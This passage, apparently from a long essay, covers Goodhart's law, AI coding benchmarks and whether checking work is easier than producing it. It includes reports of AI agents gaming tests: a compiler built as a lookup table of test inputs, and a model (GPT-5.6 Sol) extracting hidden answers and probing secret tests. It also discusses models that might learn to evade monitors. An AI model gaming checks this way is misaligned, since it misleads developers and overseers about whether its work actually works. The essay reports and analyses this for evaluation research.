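| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Selection still helps here, because the winner's quality rises with the number of candidates, while a candidate picked at random has an average quality of 0. But the score also overstates the winner's quality by more as candidates are added. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect regressional Goodhart and considers it the easiest kind to correct, since anyone who knows the two distributions can calculate the expected quality for a given score. In this example the correction is to halve the winner's score. This corrects the estimate but doesn't produce a better program, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The best of the 1,000 candidates has an average quality of 3.24, and the selector usually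 picks a different one. A noisier test makes the selected program worse on average. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the best score rises to about 10, and only 1.0 of that is quality.

Much depends on how often large errors occur. A standard normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, which is also bell-shaped but exceeds 100 about once in 314 draws. If the errors in the example follow a Cauchy distribution, the best of 1,000 scores is above 460 half the time, and the winner's quality averages less than 0.01. This is barely better than picking a program at random, because the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest positive error. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, the expected quality of candidates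 above a cut-off falls back to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of it with a light enough tail, expected quality grows without limit.

The same paper shows that heavy tails can defeat the usual safeguard in training, a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that one output in 100 gets a reward that is too high by 1,000. Its average reward rises by 10. An error of a million in one output out of 100,000 also adds 10, but changes the model's behavior far less often. With a heavy-tailed error, the penalty can therefore shrink towards zero while the average reward stays high. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, trained to score text as human raters would, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 rules out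 enormous errors, but it no longer separates good programs from bad ones when most candidates reach 1.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that quality and error are independent in practice. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), some heavy-tailed errors can make the score negatively correlated with quality, in which case people should stop trying to maximise the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where the lowest-quality candidates tend to have the largest errors, so choosing the highest score means choosing the worst candidate. A similar pattern is plausible in software, because a programmer who spends time finding ways around the tests has less time to work on the program.

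### Reward hacking

Suppose an agent has ten hours to work on a program. Each hour spent improving the program adds 1 to its quality, and each hour spent exploiting weaknesses in the tests adds 3 to the error in its score. Ten hours of improvement give the program a score and a quality of 10, while ten hours of exploiting the tests give it a score of 30 and a quality of 0. Anyone who selects by score will choose the second program. Halving the score no longer corrects for the error, because the error no longer comes from luck. Running the same tests again doesn't help either, since the exploit works every time.

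Exploiting the tests in this way is reward hacking. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) try to measure it by giving agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see one set of tests, which checks each feature separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. Reward hacking is measured as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

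All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The largest gap on programs of more than 25,000 lines was 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a stored table.

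That lookup table is plainly reward hacking, but Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A programmer who honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, which suggests that part of the gap is lack of skill. Whichever the cause, a developer who sees only the visible tests runs the same risk of accepting software that doesn't work.

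Reward hacking can also ruin a measurement of ability. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

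| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether the model did the task it was given, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past checks, which is a different ability from programming, though it matters to anyone worried about what the model might do without permission. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. METR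 instead relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR found the cheating partly reassuring because it was easy to see. If OpenAI could detect this behaviour, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR would worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This argument applies Goodhart's law to safety monitoring. A company that trained its models to set off fewer alarms might get better behaviour, or the same behaviour without the alarms. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, where signs of cheating often appear. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

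### Better tests and secret tests

One reply is that the tests were poor and people should write better ones. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, tried to do this with a benchmark of 150 tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects set the requirements, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and one that passes them all earns points for quality. The task writers check their own grading by submitting deliberately bad solutions, to see whether any pass, and unusual but valid ones, to see whether any fail. When a valid patch uses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to fit. This step would have solved the problem with `get_annotation`.

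In one task the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest another way. The output was the same as if the patch had used the function throughout, so no test of the program's behaviour could distinguish the two. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. The maintainer made it an essential requirement that every line be printed through the function, so the patch failed.

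Cognition, which has a commercial interest in the subject, claims that its benchmark wrongly accepts 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-Bench Pro. The method looks sound, but 150 tasks at 40 hours each take at least 6,000 hours of experts' time, which few projects could devote to their own tests.

Keeping tests secret takes less effort, and the hidden tests in *SpecBench* did reveal bad programs. But the tests in SWE-bench were always hidden, and agents can sometimes find the answers elsewhere, such as in a project's later history, which contains the human programmer's fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its testers delete this history and cut off network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar repairs. These repairs don't remove what a model remembers from training. And if a company tries 1,000 versions of an agent and keeps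 the one with the best hidden-test score, it is selecting on the hidden tests too, which has the consequences shown in the table of candidates above.

Selecting agents on a different score from the one they try to improve may reduce reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own agents and keeps these two scores separate. Later agents hacked less than earlier ones on 38 test cases of a kind not used in selection. This is evidence that strong selection need not make reward hacking worse, though the experiment does not identify which changes to the agents reduced it.

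### Reviewers and revision

Human reviewers can see problems that tests miss, but their approval is also an imperfect measure. It can be noisy, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches in METR's study shows. Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches that AI agents claimed would make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of the software's speed. Among the merged patches that came with tests, most had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests gave no evidence that the patch had improved anything.

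Reviewers show little sign of favouring patches with tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 62% of 2,176 AI-written changes that included tests and 77% of 2,211 that did not. The changes without tests may have been smaller and safer, so this doesn't show that tests put reviewers off. But an agent trained to get its patches merged would have no obvious reason to write tests. As an easy remedy, FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the old code and requires them to fail.

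AI models can take over some of the reviewing. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, investigator agents working with a human researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249. They disagreed most about tests that covered too little, which engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If that pattern holds elsewhere, model reviewers are weakest at noticing tests that let bad code through.

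Software can also remove unnecessary changes before a person reads a patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes undoing each change in turn and leaving it out if the agent's own tests still pass. Of 6,724 patches that had solved their tasks, only 2,495 came with tests that passed reliably enough for this, and 1,468 of those contained only one unit of code, so there was nothing to remove. The method is also subject to Goodhart's law. If no test covers a rare case, the code that handles it looks unnecessary, so the clean-up could remove code that a good programmer would include.

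Letting agents revise their work would probably narrow the gap that METR found, though it would take some of reviewers' time. One comment from a maintainer would have fixed the `LOG_WARNING()` patch. The *SpecBench* results suggest that the content of the feedback matters more than the number of attempts. Those agents revised their programs many times, but their only feedback came from visible tests they already passed, and they often still failed the hidden tests. A maintainer's comment gives the agent information that the tests do not contain.

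### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models write patches that meet more of maintainers' requirements. When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. In October, LLM Reference, which copies Cognition's published results, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 on version 1.1. The two figures are not strictly comparable because, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, version 1.1 gives zero to any run in which an agent looked up the solution online. The score also combines quality points with outright failures, so 54.6 does not mean that maintainers would merge 54.6% of the patches.

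A higher score doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because models have also become better at passing ordinary tests. In METR's data, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, which would mean the gap was widening. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The data are compatible with a gap that was growing, shrinking or staying the same.

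Figures from companies' own projects are more favourable to AI. *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones* (Danjou, 2026) covers 153,000 merges by 160 engineering teams over 90 days. Changes written with AI help broke the main version of the software 1.9% of the time, and other changes 4.4%. The data come from Mergify, which sells software for managing merges. They include only changes that teams had decided to merge, and programmers may have used AI for the easier ones. Code that breaks nothing when it is merged can also be hard to maintain.

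Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, expects such gaps not to matter for long. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his view that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. At that rate, the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions would grow from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8 minutes to the 50 minutes that tests gave it in about 8 to 16 months. But the time horizon based on tests would also grow, and if both grew at the same rate, the tests would still overstate the newer model's time horizon about sixfold.

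## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

Checking is clearly easier than producing for some tasks but not for others. Running a test suite, for example, usually takes far less work than writing the program it tests. People often generalise from cases like this, and if they were right, they could let AI systems produce almost anything and spend little effort checking the results. But for a large family of mathematical problems, nobody has proved that checking is easier.

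### Factors and certificates

To find two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051, you could divide it by each prime number in turn. The twenty-third division, by 83, leaves no remainder and gives 97. Checking this answer takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get longer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) includes the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the RSA encryption that protects online payments and messages depends on that difficulty.

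No one has proved that large numbers can't be factored quickly. The number 8,051 has a shortcut because it is 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A cleverer shortcut might work for every number. In November 2026 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he had heard many rumours of an AI company finding one. He soon added that he was nearly certain only of something far short of a fast factoring method. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA.

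Theorists study the difference between finding and checking through a class of yes-or-no problems called NP. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is no. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. For example, 83 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a fast checking program V and a polynomial p such that the answer for x is yes exactly when V accepts (x, w) for some certificate w no longer than p(|x|), where |x| is the length of x.

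*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. No known method finds such a group much faster than trying every set of 300 people. Formal proofs fit the definition too. If the question is whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols, the proof is the certificate.

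The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Nobody has proved whether NP also contains problems outside P, which is known as the P versus NP question, but most theorists believe it does. If they are right, finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one.

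Two recent results have moved opinion on P ≠ NP in opposite directions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. The algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the work must grow with the number of variables. In November both companies released proofs of a result that resembles P ≠ NP but concerns only calculations made of additions and multiplications. For a grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both are also defined for larger grids. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of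 the grid's width. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the first result lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% and the second raised it to 96%.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would be little help in judging any particular task, because the classes describe how the work grows on the hardest inputs as they get longer without limit. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The result could be a landmark in theory and still make no difference on any real computer. Problems that are hard in theory are also often manageable in practice. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely meet an NP problem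 they can't solve unless they go looking for one. He recalls in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a proof of P = NP was once supposed to give computers an efficient way to find mathematical proofs. AI models now find many proofs without that result.

The definition of NP also guarantees certificates only for yes answers. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances and confirm that a trip of that length existed. Showing that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). By June 2003 the researchers had already shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so they knew that Helsgaun's route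 was at most 69 units too long, which would have been proof enough for a delivery company.

### Wei's verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) uses the same contrast to predict what AI will learn to do. Wei, an AI researcher, starts with sudoku, which takes many tries to solve but very little time to check. Writing the code for a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any visitor can quickly see whether the site works. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

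The Instagram example is less convincing than the sudoku one. A visitor can see that photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or can handle ten times as many users.

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition problem immediately, and with a thorough test suite, a programmer doesn't have to read each solution. But the preparation has to be good. The tests in SWE-bench were quick to run, but maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI patches that passed them.

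His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The table applies his five conditions for verifiability to three examples.

| Wei's condition | Factoring a 2,000-digit number | Finding a shorter delivery route | Proposing a healthier diet |
|---|---|---|---|
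| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Checking one answer takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes | Only at great expense |
| The result of the check closely tracks quality | Yes | Yes | No |
| The check can rank answers, not just pass or fail them | No | Yes | Roughly |

Factoring shows why the last condition matters. The product of 2 and 4,025 is 8,050, which misses 8,051 by 1, but trying that pair doesn't bring anyone closer to finding 83 and 97. Wei suggests getting a graded score by averaging passes and fails over many problems. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the training method that compares each attempt with its group's average, if all eight attempts in a group fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

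A shorter route, by contrast, is progress even if it isn't the shortest. Wei's main success story is similar. Google's AlphaEvolve repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps those that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. Wei says this problem meets all five conditions. Strictly, a quick check can confirm only that the eleven fit and that the outer hexagon is smaller than the previous best, not that it is the smallest possible. AlphaEvolve can make progress without that proof, as Helsgaun did.

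Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks proposed in AI have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence because it leaves few such benchmarks for comparison. The phrase "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to disprove. If AI never factors a 2,000-digit number, a defender of the law can say that the task was impossible all along. The law is more useful as advice about where to expect fast progress, and the recent run of Lean-checked proofs fits it well.

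### Wentworth's argument and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the claim that checking is generally easier than producing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022). He thinks its supporters rely on examples from NP. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples show only that checking is easier than finding a solution for problems of that kind.

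His counterexample is writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program halts. Alan Turing showed this in 1936, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. Suppose a program H always correctly reported whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of the result, looping for ever if H reports that D halts and stopping if H reports that it doesn't. H would be wrong about D either way.

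Commenters objected that Wentworth's example compares two different tasks. In factoring, the problem is fixed and someone looks for its solution. In Wentworth's example, someone writes a program that is easy to understand, but the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. A checker who accepted only programs without loops or recursion (a program calling itself) could approve "hello" immediately.

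The most practical reply extends this by noting that someone who asks for a halting program can reject one she can't check and ask for another. The supplier might send a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. She can ask for a simpler program instead of settling whether arithmetic is consistent. On this view, a person who delegates work only needs to be able to check *some* good candidates, and Turing's theorem doesn't prevent that.

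Many websites already apply the same rule. They don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to confirm that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead, which gives users less freedom but is easier to check.

The rule fails when the checker doesn't realise that she can't check something. Wentworth answered that a hostile supplier would look for those cases, where a program seems obviously fine but isn't. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He said almost no one would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. His opponent replied that no one would feel competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

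Wentworth and his opponent also disagreed about how much a second expert could help. It may be very hard to find a security hole in a large program, but once somebody points it out, checking that it exists is usually easy. As evidence, the opponent cited results from a contest for C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. Laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explains them. Wentworth thought this weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that nobody could recognise. That is a fair objection to counting known examples, but it doesn't apply where there is another way to find out the truth, as when someone proves that a security hole exists by breaking in.

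Another commenter raised a problem that this exchange leaves open. Suppose an AI system points out a flaw, people fix it, the system points out another, and so on. Each step is easy to check, but no single step shows that nothing is wrong any more, which is the point people want to reach. A long search that finds no more flaws is evidence that none remain but not a certificate, just as fourteen months without a shorter Swedish route would have been evidence that none existed.

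Semiprimes, also raised in the discussion, are a better counterexample than the halting program. A semiprime is the product of two primes, so you can make a large one by multiplying two large primes, but confirming that a number is semiprime seems to require factoring it. This is Cook's example in reverse. The check takes a split second if the supplier provides the two primes with the number, but may be infeasible otherwise. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether "verifying" means checking an answer alone or checking it with its evidence.

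The newsletter Computer Things points out that a program that halts has a certificate, which is the number of steps it takes. A checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. A program that runs forever has no such number. Even when a program does halt, the check can be impractical, because a short program can run for more steps than any computer could carry out.

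### Claims about every input

"This program is safe" usually means that no input makes it do something harmful. A single harmful input proves the claim false. Testing can confirm the claim only by covering every input, which would take a fast machine about 585 years even for a program that only adds two 32-bit numbers.

A million computers could finish those tests in about five hours. But those two numbers take up only 64 bits, enough for eight characters of plain text. For sixteen characters, the same computers would need about 10 million billion years, so faster machines don't solve the problem.

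Testing a random sample of inputs is feasible but gives a weaker guarantee than testing every input. If a program passes a billion tests on randomly chosen inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a billion. Up to about 55 billion of all 64-bit inputs could still fail. That may be acceptable if failures occur at random in use, but an attacker who chooses the inputs needs only one that fails.

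### Supplied proofs

A proof can replace all of those tests. For example, nobody could test every whole number n to confirm that n² + n is always even. But n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is even. Finding this argument is harder than checking it, which takes readers seconds. In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula proposed a scheme for software that he named proof-carrying code. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

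The safety rules have to be precise enough to be used in a proof, and somebody has to find the proof, which may not exist. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, by pron, explains this using the halting problem. If every true statement about whether a program halts had a proof from some fixed set of axioms, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing all the possible proofs until it reached one that settled the question, which is impossible. So for any consistent set of axioms, some programs never halt but can't be proved from those axioms to never halt. A customer can still reject such programs and ask for one that comes with a proof.

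The difficulty of checking also depends on how much the supplier provides. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) compares finding true assertions about a program, such as "this counter is never negative", with checking supplied assertions. It makes precise the common belief that finding them is harder. But it also extends Henry Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, to both tasks, so an assertion alone isn't enough to make checking possible for every program. A full proof gives the checker every step as well as the assertion.

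### Interactive proofs

Some claims may have no proof short enough to read, but asking questions can help check them. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier asks questions, some chosen at random, of an untrusted prover with much more computing power. In 1990 Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how to use such questions to check a count over a vast number of cases.

Suppose the claim is that no setting of n bits makes a system fail. The verifier first needs a polynomial g that equals 1 for every setting that causes a failure and 0 for every other setting. If the failure condition is a logical formula, building g is routine. The sum of g over all 2ⁿ settings is the number of settings that cause a failure, so the claim is that this sum is 0.

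Suppose there are two bits and the system fails only when both are 1. Then g = x₁x₂ and the true total is 1, but a dishonest prover claims it is 0.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x₁, with both values of x₂ already added in. The true formula is x₁ × 0 + x₁ × 1 = x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false formula, say the constant 0.
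2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and sets x₁ to it. The prover's formula gives 0 there and the true one gives 5, so the prover now has to defend another false total.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in x₂. The true one is 5x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so the prover lies again and sends 0.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and works out g(5, 3) = 15 without any help. The prover's last formula gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

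The prover could have sent other false formulas, but two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier misses a false formula only if it happens to pick the crossing point. In practice both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. With 64 bits, a prime just above 2⁶⁴ and formulas whose highest power is 100, the verifier asks 64 questions instead of running 2⁶⁴ tests, and a dishonest prover goes undetected less than once in a million billion attempts.

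Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include many strategy questions, such as whether the first player in a large board game can force a win. One commenter on Wentworth's post had suggested that another such problem is checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world.

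In an interactive proof, the verifier accepts a tiny risk of error and needs random choices that the prover can't predict. The prover may have to do as much work as testing every input, so the total work may not fall. The biggest restriction is that someone has to write the claim as an exact formula. Proposals to have AI models debate each other in front of a human judge draw on this theory, but they apply it to questions for which no formula exists.

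### From theorems to ideas

Nobody has defined exactly what makes a research direction good, so the question "Is this a good research direction?" can't be classified as inside or outside NP, which is a class of exactly stated problems. People could agree on an exact substitute, such as whether a project will lead to a paper with 100 citations within ten years. The answer would be easy to check, but only after ten years, and citations are a proxy for what people care about.

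The recent work on permanents shows how long it can take to judge whether a research direction was good. In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni published the first paper on Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that aimed to use advanced geometry and algebra to separate the permanent from the determinant and eventually to attack P versus NP. In November 2026 the AI-written proofs settled the question about permanents, and Aaronson notes that they took a more direct route and did not use the programme. Someone could say that the programme was not a good direction because another method reached its first target. Someone else could reply that it produced worthwhile mathematics and may yet help with P versus NP. They could still disagree after 25 years, even though everyone can now check the theorem.

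Judging an idea is much easier when people have already agreed on the problem. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades, so they only had to confirm that the new one worked. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow predicted that referees would leave the checking of proofs to machines and spend more time on whether a paper deserves publication. Checking proofs has become easier since then, but the theorems about certificates don't make it easier to decide whether a paper deserves publication.

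The analogy partly holds, because some objections to an idea come with evidence that is easy to check. If a critic says that somebody has already done the work, the reviewer can check the earlier paper the critic supplies, whereas confirming that nobody has done it would mean searching everything ever published. The objection that a trial needs 10,000 patients when only 3,000 people have the disease takes a minute to confirm. A reviewer can therefore use AI critics to find faults in a proposal without trusting them, as long as each fault comes with its evidence. If the critics find nothing, she learns less, because a dull proposal may have no faults of this kind.

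People can also still reject whatever they can't check, but they lose more by doing so with research proposals than with programs. Plenty of simple programs halt, so a customer who turns down the obscure ones loses nothing. But an original research idea is often hard to judge for the same reasons that make it original. A funder who backs only proposals that reviewers can assess with confidence will avoid a lot of nonsense but also turn away some of the best work.

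## Cheap ideas and scarce judgment

Until recently, the effort of writing a research proposal limited how many proposals a reviewer had to read. In March 2026, in the episode *Terence Tao* of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Tao argued that AI had removed this limit by driving the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", as the internet had done for communication. People can now produce thousands of theories about one scientific problem, and in his view the bottleneck has moved to verifying and evaluating them. Scientists can debate a single paper and agree about it within a few years, but they can't do that for a thousand new theories a day.

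Proof assistants have made it much easier to verify results that people can state formally, but there is no comparable tool for deciding which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are worth a month of a mathematician's time. Tao's claim is therefore most convincing for evaluation, and for verification in fields where checking a result requires an experiment.

### Kepler's six planets

Tao's main example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who first believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted exactly between the orbits of the six known planets. To test this he needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any earlier ones. They showed that his theory was wrong by about 10%. After years of further attempts he found that the planets move in ellipses. Tao thinks we should celebrate Brahe as well as Kepler, because without Brahe's data Kepler could not have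 told his good ideas from his bad ones.

Kepler's third law is that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Mars's year is 1.881 Earth years and its distance from the Sun is 1.524 times Earth's, and both 1.881² and 1.524³ come to about 3.54. Kepler had only six planets to check the law against, and Tao thinks he was lucky that it was right.

Johann Bode was less lucky with the rule he promoted, which puts the planets from Venus outwards at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units from the Sun, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule predicted something at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, and astronomers found Ceres there in 1801. It also predicted 19.6 for the planet after Saturn, and Uranus is at 19.2. The rule was a numerical fluke, but it passed every new test for more than sixty years, until astronomers found Neptune in 1846 at 30.1, not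 the predicted 38.8.

Good ideas can also look bad for a long time. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, but his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a thousand years. A reviewer who judged the two models by accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's. Tao adds that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a niche subject for years. He concludes that nobody can grade an idea in isolation, because its value depends partly on what people later do with it.

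### A thousand ideas, then ten thousand

Even a competent reviewer can fail when the number of ideas grows sharply. Suppose she reviews 1,000 ideas, 1% of which are good, and accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. AI then raises the number of ideas to 10,000, but only 0.2% of them are good.

| | 1,000 ideas | 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas in the pool | 10 | 20 |
| Good ideas accepted | 8 | 16 |
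| Bad ideas accepted | 99 | 998 |
| Share of accepted ideas that are good | 7.5% | 1.6% |

The reviewer accepts twice as many good ideas, but somebody now has to find them among 1,014 accepted ideas instead of 107. She is as accurate as before. In both pools, her approval multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 80/10, or 8. The odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99 in the small pool and from 1:499 to 8:499 in the large one.

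The result depends mostly on the falling share of good ideas. If 1% of the 10,000 were good, she would accept 80 good ideas and 990 bad ones, the same proportion as before. The result also depends on how often she accepts bad ideas. If she never missed a good idea, only 20 of the 1,018 ideas she accepted would be good. If she instead accepted 1% of bad ideas rather than 10%, 16 of about 116 would be good.

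The table's figures also hold only if she reads all 10,000 ideas as carefully as she read 1,000. If she has time for only 1,000 and picks them at random, she will see about 2 good ideas and accept 1.6 of them, compared with 8 before AI arrived, even though more good ideas now exist.

Further rounds of review can help. A second, equally accurate reviewer would reduce the 1,014 accepted ideas to about 13 good and 100 bad, and a third would leave about 10 of each. But this works only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three accept the same bad ideas, the extra rounds remove none of them.

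The larger pool is worth having only if its extra good ideas justify the extra reading and follow-up. Suppose a good idea is worth V, reading an idea takes resources worth r, and following up an accepted idea takes resources worth c. The small pool gives 8V − 107c − 1,000r, and the large pool gives 16V − 1,014c − 10,000r. The large pool is better only if V is more than about 113c + 1,125r. A search for new drugs might pass this test if a machine can screen each candidate cheaply. If every accepted idea takes a doctoral student a year, a good idea has to be worth more than 113 student-years, even without counting the reading.

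The 1% in the example is plausible. Tao told Patel that when people systematically ran AI tools on Erdős's problems, the tools succeeded on 1% or 2% of them, although the publicised successes suggested a higher rate. That rate can change quickly. The results OpenAI released seven months later covered about 9% of the problems it had given its model, though many were partial.

### Rating ideas and trying them

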